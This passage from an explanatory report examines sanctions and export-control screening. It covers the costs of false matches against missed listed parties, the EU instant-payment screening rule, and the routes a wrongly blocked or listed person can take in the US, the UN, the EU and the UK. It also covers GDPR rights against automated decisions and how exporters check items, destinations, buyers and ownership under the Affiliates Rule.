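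Charities that work in sanctioned or war-torn countries can be unprofitable for banks to serve for the same reason. About two-thirds of the US nonprofits in the 2017 survey described earlier had trouble with financial services, though some of the problems came from money-laundering rules rather than sanctions.

One bank's policy can affect many migrants. Bank of America served 67,000 Iranian citizens and made them prove repeatedly where they lived, at the risk of losing their accounts. The case complicates the charge of over-compliance, because the bank did not turn Iranians away as a group. The court's opinion does not give how many accounts the bank closed under the policy.

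The effects can spread further when banks cut off other banks. A correspondent bank makes payments for a foreign bank, often in a currency the foreign bank can't handle itself. It doesn't know the foreign bank's customers, so it has less information for clearing alerts. If it ends the relationship, all of those customers, including those no software has ever flagged, lose that route for their payments.

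The Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Sanctions risk was one likely cause, along with low profits and the cost of money-laundering checks, so the decline is not a measure of sanctions over-compliance.

Firms can also avoid risk by not offering a service. Before the EU changed its rules, some payment firms delayed offering cross-border instant payments, partly because of false alerts. Their customers were worse off, but a count of rejected payments or closed accounts would not include them.

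### Misses also have victims

The calculation so far counts a miss only as a cost to the bank and leaves out the people sanctions are meant to protect. Allen and Hatfield point out that weak screening harms national security because it lets threat actors move money more easily. In the 2015 American Express case, the man who received the prepaid card was on the SDN List in connection with the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The harm such a payment could cause has little to do with its size or the eventual penalty.

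Adding this harm to the formula lowers the cut-off again:

| Costs counted | Wrong hold | Miss | Hold if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own | $50 | $400,000 | 0.0125% |
| The bank's, if one miss in ten is penalized | $50 | $40,000 | 0.125% |
| The bank's and the customer's | $5,050 | $400,000 | 1.25% |
| The same, plus $10 million of harm to others from a miss | $5,050 | $10,400,000 | 0.049% |

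With a $5,000 loss to each customer, the bank's original cut-off of 0.0125% would be right for society as a whole if a miss cost about $40.4 million in total. Failing to stop a payment for a part that a weapons program could not otherwise obtain might do that much damage, but failing to stop a card used for everyday purchases probably would not. A single cut-off for every list and every kind of payment is therefore likely to be too cautious in some cases and too lax in others.

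Governments may also want banks to be cautious. OFAC's guidelines list "nonresident aliens" and "foreign customers" among high-risk customers, and the good-faith clause lets banks act on such guidance without fear of lawsuits. Without the clause, a bank with a doubtful match could be penalized for releasing the money or sued for holding it.

This is a good argument for protecting the bank, but not for making innocent customers bear the loss. If the public benefits from holding 8,000 innocent payments to stop one dangerous one, it could compensate the customers whose payments were held.

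The number of payments the bank holds would depend on who pays the compensation. If the bank had to pay the $5,000 itself, its cut-off would rise to 1.25%, and it would hold fewer payments and miss more listed parties. If the government paid, the bank would stay as cautious as before, but taxpayers would bear the cost. The government would then have a reason to improve sparse list entries, because each one that caused false matches would cost it money.

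Making banks pay damages for every wrong hold could also backfire, because they might close the accounts of customers with common names before any alert arose. To prevent that, the law would have to limit account closures as well.

### How the EU changed screening for instant payments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) instead changed when banks screen, replacing checks during each instant euro payment with the daily customer checks described earlier. Firms must also check their customers immediately after a new or amended asset freeze takes effect. During an instant payment, neither firm may check the sender or recipient against the EU's asset-freeze lists.

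This works because the same rule covers the firms at both ends of the payment. If someone in Lisbon sends €50 to someone in Berlin, the Portuguese bank has already checked the sender and the German bank has already checked the recipient. A false match still produces an alert, and the regulation does not say how firms should treat the customer's account while staff investigate, so a cautious bank might restrict it.

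The regulation also changes the risk for firms that screen too much. Countries must set the maximum fine for violating the screening article to at least 10% of annual turnover for a company and at least €5 million for an individual. The wording appears to cover firms that carry out forbidden checks during payments as well as firms that skip the daily checks. But the preamble mentions only failures to check customers, so it is uncertain whether a regulator would ever fine a bank heavily for excessive screening.

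A separate part of the regulation requires the bank to compare the recipient's name with the name on the account before the sender authorizes a transfer. If the names almost match, the bank shows the sender the real account name, and the sender decides whether to continue. The bank may not use the check to prevent the payment.

Liability for that check depends mainly on whether the bank carried it out properly. If it did, it is not liable when the customer enters the wrong account number and the money goes to a stranger. If it didn't, and the payment went astray as a result, it must refund the customer. A sanctions law could similarly protect banks that followed a specified screening procedure and still missed someone. Banks would then have less reason to hold every doubtful payment, but they might follow the procedure mechanically and ignore other warning signs.

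Broader guidelines on sanctions compliance from the European Banking Authority, the EU agency that sets common standards for bank supervision, have applied since December 30, 2025. They cover how payment firms should choose, calibrate and test their screening systems, but they do not set a maximum false positive rate or give wrongly stopped customers a right to compensation.

### Early evidence of the EU's results

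Instant payments have grown quickly. In 2022, the European Commission put their share of euro transfers at 11%. By the first quarter of 2026, they made up 35.6% of transfers in the wider European payment area, according to the European Payments Council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026). The number of instant payments rose 73% in 2025, to 10.1 billion.

At least some of this growth came from the regulation. Theal (2026), at Luxembourg's central bank, compared payment firms that had to offer instant transfers by October 2025 with payment and electronic money institutions that did not yet have to. The regulation raised the instant share of transfers sent by roughly 0.8 to 1 percentage point in early 2025 and by about 1.5 to 2 points late in the year. That added several hundred thousand instant payments a month.

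These figures don't show that fewer innocent people have their payments stopped. The regulation also required firms to offer instant payments and to charge no more for them than for ordinary transfers, and either requirement could explain the growth. The industry survey in which 54% of banks described a surge in rejections is also hard to interpret. If payments rise by 73% and the rejection rate stays the same, rejections rise by 73% too.

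Payments that begin or end outside the area are still a problem, because a firm in Spain can't assume that a bank in Mexico has checked its customers against EU lists. *OCT Inst* (2026), from the Euro Banking Association, an industry group unconnected with the regulator, reports that firms sometimes reject such payments because they have to screen them within tight time limits. Inconsistent rejection codes can make it harder for customers to find out why.

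Better data should come from the firms. The European Union requires them to report each year what share of their payments they rejected because of EU asset freezes, counting domestic and cross-border payments separately. The first reports were due in April 2025 and were to cover the period from October 2022, before the change, but the European Banking Authority (EBA) postponed the first reports in a common format until April 2026. That month, the EBA decided that national authorities would send it the figures, which it would forward to the European Commission. No comparison of rejection rates before and after the change appears to have been published.

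The European Commission must report by October 9, 2028, on whether the screening rule has prevented unnecessary obstacles to instant payments. The rejection figures alone could make the rule look more successful than it is. The rule bars firms from checking each instant payment against the EU's asset-freeze lists while processing it, so rejections attributed to those lists should fall almost automatically. The figures would also leave out payments that firms reject because of American or national lists. Firms do not have to report how many listed people they missed, so the figures cannot show whether daily checks catch as many of them as checking each payment did.

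## How a wrongly blocked person gets released

A person whose money a bank has frozen may complain that the bank has mistaken them for someone on the list, which the bank can correct, or that they should not be on the list, which is a government decision no bank can change. Alessandro Bazzoni, a restaurant owner in Verona, had the second complaint. The US government had confused him with someone else and put his company's name on the SDN List, so a bank could not correct the mistake.

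In the United States, a delisting petition is only for people whom OFAC has listed or otherwise sanctioned, according to a June FAQ (OFAC, 2026). Anyone mistaken for a listed person should contact OFAC's Compliance Hotline instead, but the hotline does not confirm matches or false positives.

### "I am not the person on the list"

Suppose a US bank freezes $8,000 belonging to a woman who shares a name with someone on the SDN List. The bank must report the block to OFAC, but OFAC does not require the bank to tell her, though it may. So she may first learn of the freeze when her rent payment fails.

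OFAC's *Reporting and Procedures Regulations* (1997) allowed any party to a transaction to apply for the release of funds blocked because of mistaken identity (31 CFR 501.806). The applicant named the bank, the amount, the date and the other people involved, attached documents such as invoices, and explained why the bank had the wrong person. If OFAC's director agreed, OFAC would direct the bank to return the money.

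OFAC rewrote the procedure in May 2024. The new text in the Federal Register covers any kind of property and more kinds of mistakes, including typing errors. But only the firm that blocked the property can now request a "Compliance Release" from OFAC. The firm's request should explain the error and, where relevant, include a copy of the owner's identity document. The woman can give her passport to the bank, but she cannot use this procedure to send it to OFAC herself.

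Several commenters objected, and OFAC responded that October in its final rule, *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2024). Two had asked OFAC to keep the procedure open to every party, but it declined because excluded parties could still apply for a specific license. Another suggestion was a 30-day deadline for OFAC's decisions. OFAC refused to set any deadline because some requests need more review than others.

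Another commenter questioned whether OFAC could make firms ask permission to release money they should never have blocked, such as an American's money frozen over a false match. OFAC replied that the procedure is optional. If a firm determines there was never a valid reason to block the property, it may treat the property as not blocked, provided it notifies OFAC.

Under OFAC's FAQ 1196, a firm that blocked and reported property by mistake may release it and file an unblocking report that cites the FAQ in place of a license. But OFAC warns that the firm could face civil penalties if a blocked person does have an interest in the property. The firm can instead seek a Compliance Release, which lets OFAC check its conclusion first. OFAC advises an affected person to deal directly with the firm in cases of mistaken identity, or to apply for a specific license.

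When the mistake is obvious, such as a misread birth date, the current rules can be faster than the old ones because the bank can release the money the same day without waiting for an official. Doubtful cases are harder, because the bank takes the risk of releasing the money and the customer can no longer ask OFAC for a Compliance Release. With the invented costs used earlier, holding the payment would save the bank money unless the woman could convince it that the chance of a true match was no more than 1 in 8,000.

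A birth date and passport number that conflict with the list entry might be enough to show that a blocked person isn't the one listed. But if the entry contains only a name, nothing in her passport can conflict with it. OFAC may then be the only body able to tell them apart, since its file on the listed person may contain more than the public entry. The bank can ask OFAC to check by requesting a Compliance Release. If the bank won't, her remaining formal route to OFAC is to apply for a license.

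### A license to use one's own money

No sanction prohibits this woman from using her own money, so she does not legally need a specific license. In practice, though, having one would reassure the bank.

OFAC encourages applicants to include the numbers that its reporting system assigned to the blocked property. A wrongly blocked person would have to get these numbers from the bank. She can also ask to present her case orally, but according to the 2024 rule, OFAC rarely grants such requests.

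OFAC expects 9,700 applications a year for the release of blocked funds, about one for every six reports of blocked financial property. Applicants can be listed people, their business partners, or people who say they were mistaken for someone else. OFAC's filing does not separate these groups or give approval rates or waiting times.

The same filing gives a rough idea of how many mistaken blocks firms reverse. OFAC expects 1,322 reports a year of property that firms have unblocked or transferred, up from an earlier estimate of 700. Firms must file a report when they reverse a mistaken block that they had reported, but usually not when they release property under a license or after a delisting. Even if all 1,322 reports concerned mistakes, they would equal only about 2% of the blocks reported each year. The true share is probably lower, because the total also includes transfers under court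 orders.

This does not mean that 98% of blocks are correct, because a mistaken block that nobody reverses produces no unblocking report. The figure also leaves out payments that banks held for a few days and released without reporting a block.

Sometimes the customer is waiting for OFAC rather than the bank, because OFAC can tell banks to notify it before they process certain transactions. A commenter proposed that OFAC decide such cases within a fixed period, such as 10 business days, so that customers would know what to expect. OFAC refused, saying that this benefit was "outweighed by the national security and foreign policy risks of releasing blocked property." But in these cases OFAC has not yet decided whether the property belongs to a blocked person.

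European customers are in a somewhat stronger position. EU asset-freeze regulations typically protect a firm from liability if it freezes money in good faith, unless someone proves that it acted negligently. A bank that ignores clear proof of a customer's identity could therefore owe damages, which gives it a reason to reconsider. The Council of the European Union, which adopts the sanctions, also has best-practice guidelines on claims of mistaken identity. There appear to be no official figures on how many people make these claims or how long they wait.

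### Petitioning OFAC for removal

A separate rule, 31 CFR 501.807, governs petitions for removal and also lets the majority owner of a listed ship apply. A petitioner can dispute the original basis for the listing, point to changed circumstances, or propose remedies such as resigning from a company. Global Sanctions' *US De-listing* gives the example of EN+, Rusal and EuroSibEnergo, which OFAC agreed to delist in 2018 after their parent company accepted major changes in corporate governance.

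On June 29, 2026, OFAC (2026) opened an online portal for petitions, which is intended to replace email submission. The form asks for identity documents, addresses from the past five years, and evidence. According to Global Sanctions, OFAC aims to check within 7 to 10 business days that the petition is complete, and then reinvestigates the case. It typically sends the first questionnaire within 90 days of opening the case. After that, the wait depends on the facts, the petitioner's answers, and any consultation with other agencies.

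Petitioners have to answer every ground for their listing. In *Goetz v. Gacki*, the US District Court for the District of Columbia describes the case of Alain Goetz, a Belgian gold trader whom OFAC listed in March 2022 over gold from conflict areas in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. OFAC gave three grounds, one of which was that he was a leader of a sanctioned refinery. Goetz persuaded OFAC to drop that ground because he was no longer the company's chief executive, but it kept him on the list on the other two.

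OFAC also rejected his offer to report his income and undergo annual audits, partly because it thought he had hidden the date he gave up control of the refinery. It denied a second petition in March 2024, and the court upheld that denial. Listed people may petition as often as they like, but OFAC can deny a repeat petition that contains no new arguments or evidence by pointing to its previous decision.

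OFAC expects about 300 petitions a year but does not appear to publish a success rate. When it invited comments on the portal, one commenter asked for statistics on outcomes and workload and for a way to track petitions. OFAC replied that it could not adopt every suggestion because of technology and budget limits.

There is no official figure for the average wait either. *How long does it take to be removed from the SDN list?*, a page on a sanctions lawyer's website, estimates that removal usually takes one to three years. Court cases include longer waits:

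- *Zevallos v. Obama et al* concerns a man listed under narcotics sanctions who renewed his petition in July 2009 and answered OFAC's questionnaire that November. He wrote three more letters asking for a response or decision. In November 2012, OFAC acknowledged receiving the last one.
- Aleksandr Okulov, listed in April 2022, sued in July 2025 over OFAC's "prolonged failure" to decide his request, according to Willkie's *Dubai resident sues OFAC for failing to adjudicate his request* (2025).
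- An Iranian former oil tanker captain alleged a delay of nearly four years, as reported by McLoone (2026), in *Iranian Captain Sues OFAC Over Delay In Blacklist Removal*.

These cases show that a petition can remain undecided for years, but they are weak evidence of the typical wait, because people who get a quick decision in their favor have no reason to sue.

### Going to court in the United States

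A listed person can ask a federal court to review the listing or OFAC's refusal to end it, but the court does not decide for itself whether the person belongs on the list. In Goetz's case, the court considered whether OFAC's decision had been "arbitrary and capricious," a standard that leaves the agency considerable room for judgment.

A court challenge can also add years to the process. OFAC listed Kamaluddin Nabizada in May 2022 for allegedly giving financial support to part of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. He petitioned for removal that October, and OFAC turned him down in 2024. Global Sanctions' *US District Court rejects Afghan sanctions delisting application* (2026) reported on September 1, more than four years after the listing, that a federal court had also rejected his challenge.

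A court that rules for the blocked person can order relief such as delisting, but it can't award damages against OFAC under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs these lawsuits (Chambers, *Sanctions 2026*, 2026).

Courts can, however, impose a deadline. In 2010, a federal appeals court told the US State Department to let an Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (PMOI), rebut the unclassified evidence for keeping it on a list of foreign terrorist organizations. Nearly two years later, the department had still not decided the group's petition. The D.C. Circuit (2012) gave it four months to act, or the court would cancel the designation itself. The department removed the group that September. The State Department's list is separate from OFAC's and has its own statute.

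### What a listed person can find out

OFAC's announcement of a listing usually gives a short account of the reasons, but a petitioner needs to know the evidence as well.

The 1997 rules let a listed person ask for the factual basis of the listing and review the materials OFAC had relied on, apart from classified, privileged or otherwise protected documents. The 2024 version of the petition rule does not contain that clause, and listed people can instead request a "courtesy document" through the portal. Global Sanctions calls this a redacted summary of the evidence, but OFAC describes it as "a list of sources" that identifies unclassified information. A list would be less useful than a summary, since a petitioner would have to find each source and guess which parts OFAC considered important.

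Anyone can also request the full record under the Freedom of Information Act, though OFAC can withhold protected material. If an important allegation rests on classified evidence, the petitioner may have to answer it without knowing its source. Governments have good reasons to protect informants and intelligence methods, but secrecy makes mistaken identity harder to discover. A petitioner who could see that a source referred to a man in another city could point out the error immediately.

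A person whom a bank has matched by mistake needs to know which list entry she matched and which details the bank thinks she shares with the listed person. She does not need the evidence against that person. SDN entries are public, so a bank could usually tell her what she needs to know without revealing secrets, but none of the OFAC procedures described here requires it to.

### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

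European courts have demanded more evidence from governments, largely because of lawsuits by Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The UN Security Council listed him in October 2001 as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets under its own law. The UN had no court where he could appeal, so he sued in the EU that December.

In September 2008, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, annulled the regulation as it applied to him. It held that EU courts had to review such measures, even those that carried out a Security Council decision, and that the EU had violated his rights by not giving him the evidence or a chance to respond. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The EU sent him a summary of reasons and listed him again.

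Kadi sued again and won a final judgment in July 2013, more than eleven years after his first lawsuit. The Court of Justice said that if a listed person disputes the reasons for the listing, the authority must substantiate at least one that is specific enough to justify it. The authority can keep evidence secret for security reasons, but judges decide whether the secrecy is justified and how much weight the evidence deserves. The court found that the EU had not substantiated any of its allegations against Kadi.

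While the litigation continued, the Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009, partly in response to court challenges like Kadi's. The Ombudsperson independently reviews petitions for removal from the UN's al-Qaeda and Islamic State sanctions list. Kadi petitioned the Ombudsperson, and the UN removed him from the list in October 2012, before his final court victory.

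The Ombudsperson spends four months gathering information from governments and then two months in discussion with the petitioner. Each stage can last up to two months longer. The Ombudsperson then sends the Security Council's sanctions committee a report and a recommendation. If the Ombudsperson recommends removing the name, the removal takes effect 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all the members agree to keep the name or one member refers the case to the full Council. A single government therefore can't keep someone on the list just by withholding its consent in the committee.

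The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2024) publishes results that OFAC does not. By September 2024, the committee had decided 102 cases through this procedure, granting 71 requests (70%) and denying 31. The successful requests removed 66 people and 28 organizations from the list. The Ombudsperson asks whether there is a reasonable basis for the listing now, and some petitioners may have cut their ties to the group, so a successful request does not necessarily mean that the original listing was wrong.

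The UN Office of the Ombudsperson handles few cases. It had accepted 111 petitions since it began and received no new ones between late March and late September 2024. Its current mandate lasts until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. People on other UN lists must use the Focal Point for De-listing instead, whose recommendations, unlike the Ombudsperson's, do not take effect by default. The Focal Point also accepts messages from people who say they have been mistaken for someone on the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list.

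### The EU and UK routes

The Council of the European Union must tell people on the EU's own lists why it listed them, directly or, if it has no address for them, by publishing a notice. They can send the Council their objections at any time, and it reviews the lists periodically. They can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the listing, normally within about two months of being notified. The Council then has to support its reasons with evidence, as Kadi's case requires.

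Winning in court may not end the freeze immediately. The annulment of an EU regulation takes effect only after the time for an appeal has passed, and the Council can use that time to list the person again for better-supported reasons. But EU courts can award damages. In 2014, the General Court awarded €50,000 to Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian company, for harm to its reputation from a listing that the Council could not justify. The Court of Justice upheld the award in 2017.

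In Britain, people listed under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 first ask the government to revoke the decision. If it refuses, they can go to the High Court, which applies the same principles it uses to review other government decisions. The government must provide a statement of reasons but can withhold information on national security and certain other grounds. Since 2022, courts have been unable to award damages for a listing unless the government acted in bad faith.

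British courts have mostly deferred to the government. Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman listed in March 2022 because of his links to the Russian oligarch Roman Abramovich, lost his Supreme Court case by four votes to one in July 2025. Neither Britain nor the EU appears to publish an official success rate or average waiting time comparable to the Ombudsperson's totals.

### Who pays, and whether the correction spreads

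The routes differ most in who can start them and whether other firms learn of the result.

| Route | Who can start it | Who decides | Time | Other firms learn of the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm unblocks by itself | The firm | The firm | No deadline | No |
| Compliance Release | The firm | OFAC | No deadline | No |
| Specific license | The affected person | OFAC | No published figures | Only those shown the license |
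| US petition | The listed person | OFAC | No deadline, sometimes years | Yes, through the SDN List |
| UN Ombudsperson | The listed person | UN committee, after a recommendation | Set stages, about a year | Yes, through the UN list |
| EU challenge | The listed person | EU courts | No deadline for judgment | Yes, through the EU list |
| UK challenge | The listed person | Government, then courts | No fixed deadline | Yes, through the UK list |

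Whichever route she uses, the affected person bears most of the losses while she waits. Blocked funds earn interest, but the interest does not make up for a lost home purchase or a missed payroll. The rules also let a bank deduct its normal service charges from a blocked account. If the bank blocked the wrong person, the good-faith protection described earlier may prevent her from recovering her losses in a US court.

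Legal fees add to the cost. In its paperwork estimate, OFAC assumes that a petition takes three hours of a lawyer's time at $72.67 an hour, or about $218, but that covers only the initial submission. Goetz also answered a questionnaire, submitted a second petition and went to court, which must have cost him far more.

A correction is more likely to reach every firm if the person really was on the list. When OFAC delists someone, it updates the SDN List, and every firm that downloads the new version receives the correction. Firms can then release the person's money without a license or a Compliance Release. But when a bank clears an unlisted woman who shares a listed person's name, no public record changes. Her next bank may stop her for the same reason and make her send the same documents again.

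Even after delisting, a bank may keep the person's account closed, as happened to the other Alessandro Bazzoni, the graphic designer. The National Law Review also points out that US delisting does not guarantee removal from other countries' lists.

Governments could give people who are often misidentified a reference number to show to banks. The US Department of Homeland Security does something similar for air travelers, who can apply for a redress number and enter it when they book a flight. A sanctions version would need to connect each number securely to one person, or a listed person could use someone else's. Applicants would also have to send identity documents to the government, which some may not want to do.

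Removing poor list entries would help wrongly blocked people without requiring them to apply. The 84 names that OFAC removed in July 2026 included dead people, defunct organizations, and targets listed more than 20 years earlier. The US Treasury acknowledged that some entries lacked enough information for effective screening. Removing an entry protects everyone who shares the name at every bank that updates its list, including people who never knew why their payments were late.

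### Rights against automated decisions in the EU

The procedures described so far apply whether a person or a program made the mistake. EU law also gives people rights that depend on how a decision was made. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

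The GDPR allows such automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorizes them and provides suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A bank might argue that sanctions law authorizes an automatic freeze. The customer could reply that the law authorizes freezing only the listed person's money, and that an asset-freeze regulation with no safeguards against false matches does not meet the GDPR's conditions.

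Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which excludes many sanctions holds because an analyst reviews the alert. But in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 may still cover a freeze if the analyst routinely follows the match score. No ruling appears to have applied this reasoning to sanctions screening.

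The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such a decision. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that a company must clearly explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. For a name match, a useful explanation could simply say that the program compared the customer's name with a particular list entry, scored the similarity at 0.93, and ignored her birth date.

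A second set of rights will apply from July 2027 under Article 76(5) of the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation. As Huyut describes it, banks may use automated processes or AI for customer checks, but certain decisions must be "subject to meaningful human intervention." These include decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, and to increase or reduce the checks on them. The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, but the right to an explanation does not cover reports of suspicious activity that a bank sends to the authorities. The article also covers occasional transactions by people without an account.

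Unlike Article 22, this rule can protect companies as well as individuals, and it applies even if a person took part in the decision. But it covers only the bank's customers and only the decisions it names. Freezing a payment is not one of them. Judging by their wording, the two provisions would probably apply to common situations as follows:

| Situation | GDPR Article 22 | Article 76(5), from July 2027 |
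|---|---|---|
| Software rejects a customer's payment with no human review | Yes, if the effect is serious enough | Probably not |
| An analyst reviews a match and freezes an account | Only if the analyst mostly follows the software | Unclear, because the customer still has an account |
| A bank closes an account after an automated match | Only if human review was not genuine | Yes |
| A bank stops a payment to someone who is not its customer | Possibly, if that person is an individual | Probably not |

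A customer whose bank closes her account would therefore have a clearer right to an explanation than one whose bank keeps the account open but freezes the money in it. The second customer could argue that freezing everything amounts to ending the relationship, but a court would have to agree. She would have a better case if the match also led the bank to increase its checks on her.

Human review helps only if the reviewer has the authority to release the money and evidence that can show the match is wrong. Neither provision requires governments to add birth dates to their lists or lets a bank release a listed person's money. The provisions could help a customer prove that the bank has the wrong person, but someone who really is on the list would still have to challenge the government that listed them.

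## How shipments are screened under export controls

Before a shipment leaves, an exporter's system has to check what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. Only the check on the recipient resembles a bank's payment screening, which mainly matches names to establish who is involved.

Suppose a company in Texas receives an order for 100 AI servers from a data center in Malaysia. The company checks the servers' specifications to see whether US law controls their export, and then whether sending them to Malaysia requires a license. It compares the buyer's name with official lists of restricted parties. It also has to ask who will use the servers, since a customer in a third country could rent them remotely.

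| Question | Usual evidence | What software can do | What people still judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the item? | Technical specifications | Look up a stored product code | Which code fits the product |
| Where is it going? | Shipping address and route | Look up the license rules for that country | Whether the goods will travel on |
| Who will receive it? | Names, addresses, ownership records | Match names and trace recorded owners | Doubtful matches and missing owners |
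| What is it for? | The customer's statement and line of business | Flag an obvious mismatch | Whether to believe the customer |

### What the item is and where it goes

The US Commerce Control List gives each type of controlled item a code, called an Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. A specialist typically classifies a product once, and the company's order system reuses the code for later sales, so an error affects every shipment of that product. If the code is too strict, every foreign buyer may wait for a license it doesn't need, however carefully the company checks buyers' names.

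Software can use the code and the destination to look up whether the sale needs a license. This is the most mechanical of the four checks, but the rules behind it can change overnight. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It cited the risk of diversion, in which goods reach a user or country that the exporter had no permission to supply.

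The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts buyers in those five countries if they or their ultimate parent companies are headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. The effect of a shipment's destination therefore now depends partly on who owns the buyer.

### Who receives it

The Consolidated Screening List combines restricted-party lists from the US Commerce, State and Treasury Departments so that exporters can search them together. Approximate matching works much as it does on the SDN List, and common names cause the same problems.

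Once exporters confirm a match, they still have to work out which restrictions apply. If the buyer is on the Entity List, the exporter has to read the entry to see which items need a license and how BIS will review an application. One entry may require a license for everything subject to BIS's rules, with a presumption of denial, while another may require one only for items on the Commerce Control List, with case-by-case review. The Unverified List names companies whose use of American goods BIS could not check for reasons outside the US government's control. A match there calls for extra care and paperwork but is not a ban.

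Some Entity List entries are addresses without a company name. BIS may list an address because a firm there registers companies for clients, and many of those companies have diverted goods. An honest business that uses the same service will match the entry exactly.

### What it is for

Exporters look for red flags, which are facts suggesting that a sale is not what it seems. A small bakery ordering advanced computers would be an obvious example. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that, under BIS's guidance, a red flag creates a duty to ask questions, and an exporter cannot "self-blind" by avoiding relevant information.

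Software can compare a customer's stated purpose with its line of business, but Avellar and Grunewald rate that check's effectiveness as low. It might catch a bakery whose order doesn't fit its business, but probably not a real cloud computing company that lies about its clients, because such companies normally buy servers. They rate broader customer checks, including searches of corporate filings for hidden owners, as medium.

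The legal risk also falls after the first sale. An exporter that ships directly to a restricted party can be liable even if it didn't know the party was restricted. But if a distributor resells the chips, Nvidia or a server maker is generally not responsible for where they go unless it knew the reseller meant to divert them. The penalties that make banks cautious therefore give a chipmaker less reason to track its products through the supply chain, although ignoring red flags can count against it.

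### Export filings and customs targeting

Before many shipments leave the country, the exporter or its freight forwarder must send details to the government's Automated Export System. When the system accepts the filing, it issues a transaction number as proof. BIS estimates that a filing takes three minutes. BIS, the Census Bureau and US Customs and Border Protection can all use the data, which the government does not publish.

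Acceptance of a filing does not mean that the government has approved the sale. A filing that falsely describes a controlled chip as an ordinary one can look complete.

US customs officers use another program, the Automated Targeting System, to choose which cargo to examine. It compares filings with watchlists and with rules that describe suspicious shipments, such as those with an unusual combination of product, route and buyer, so it can flag a shipment even if nobody involved has a name resembling a listed one. Officers can then hold and open the cargo, a check that has no real equivalent for a payment. An innocent exporter may find a suspicious pattern harder to explain than a mistaken name match, because no single document disproves the pattern.

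Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records. BIS already has the authority to review such documents, but it is unclear how systematically it does so. The agency has a small budget and outdated technology, and the check can fail if papers are forged.

### Working out who owns the buyer

The 50 percent rule is harder to apply when ownership runs through several companies. Suppose A and B are listed companies. A owns 50% of company X, X owns 30% of company Y, and B owns another 25% of Y. A's stake makes X restricted, so all of X's 30% stake in Y counts. Adding B's 25% brings the total to 55%, so Y is restricted too.

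The calculation for any company is:

Restricted share = sum of the direct stakes of its listed or restricted owners

A company is restricted if restricted owners together hold 50% or more of it. A program has to start with the listed companies and work down through their subsidiaries, because each subsidiary's status depends on the status of its owners.

A program that multiplied the stakes would clear Y by mistake. It would calculate A's indirect interest in Y as 15% (50% of 30%), which with B's 25% makes only 40%.

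If A owns 49% of X instead, X is not restricted and its stake in Y no longer counts. Only B's 25% remains, so an exporter may ship to Y. The one-point change in A's stake barely alters A and B's combined economic interest in Y, which falls from 40% to 39.7%, but it cuts the restricted share from 55% to 25%.

Often the exporter cannot see that register. Some countries do not publish shareholders, and private companies may disclose little.

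| What the exporter knows about X | Restricted share of Y | Status of Y |
|---|---|---|
| A owns 50% | 55% | Restricted |
| A owns 49% | 25% | Clear |
| A owns an unknown share | 25% or 55% | Unknown |

In the last case the exporter has no record to look up and has to infer whether A owns half of X from old filings, shared directors or a commercial database, whose entry may itself be an inference. Under the invented costs used earlier, a bank would hold a payment at a 1-in-8,000 chance of a match. If an exporter with similar costs put the chance that A owns half of X at 10%, it would refuse the sale, and in nine out of ten such cases the rule would not have covered the company it refused.

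### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

Until September 2025, Entity List restrictions covered a listed company's branches, which are legally part of it, but not its legally separate subsidiaries unless BIS listed them too. BIS worried that listed companies could set up new subsidiaries faster than it could list them.

BIS's Affiliates Rule (Federal Register, 2025) applied the 50 percent calculation to the Entity List from September 29. It also covered subsidiaries of listed military end users and of some companies on the SDN List. BIS acknowledged that the Consolidated Screening List would no longer include every company that needed a license.

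Under the rule, an exporter that knew a listed company owned part of a buyer but couldn't determine how much had to resolve the doubt, apply for a license or find an exception before shipping. A significant minority stake, such as B's 25% of Y, was a red flag even if listed companies' total stake was below 50%. Y could therefore pass the ownership calculation and still face questions that a company with no listed owner would not.

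Six weeks later, BIS suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal between the United States and China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). During the suspension, the older standard, based on whether the companies are legally distinct, applies again (Arnold & Porter, *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025).

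The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension in November 2026 to January 10, 2027. At the same time, China continued its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). BIS does not appear to have changed the January date since.

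The same facts about Y therefore have different consequences under different laws. If A and B are on the SDN List, an American bank must freeze Y's money today. If they are only on the Entity List, their ownership alone does not restrict exports to Y while the suspension lasts. An exporter's program with perfect ownership data can still give the wrong answer if it applies the wrong version of the rule.

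BIS expected the first year of suspension to reduce license applications by only 245, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025). That figure probably understates how much trade the rule affected, because an exporter that is unsure about a buyer can decline the order instead of applying for a license.

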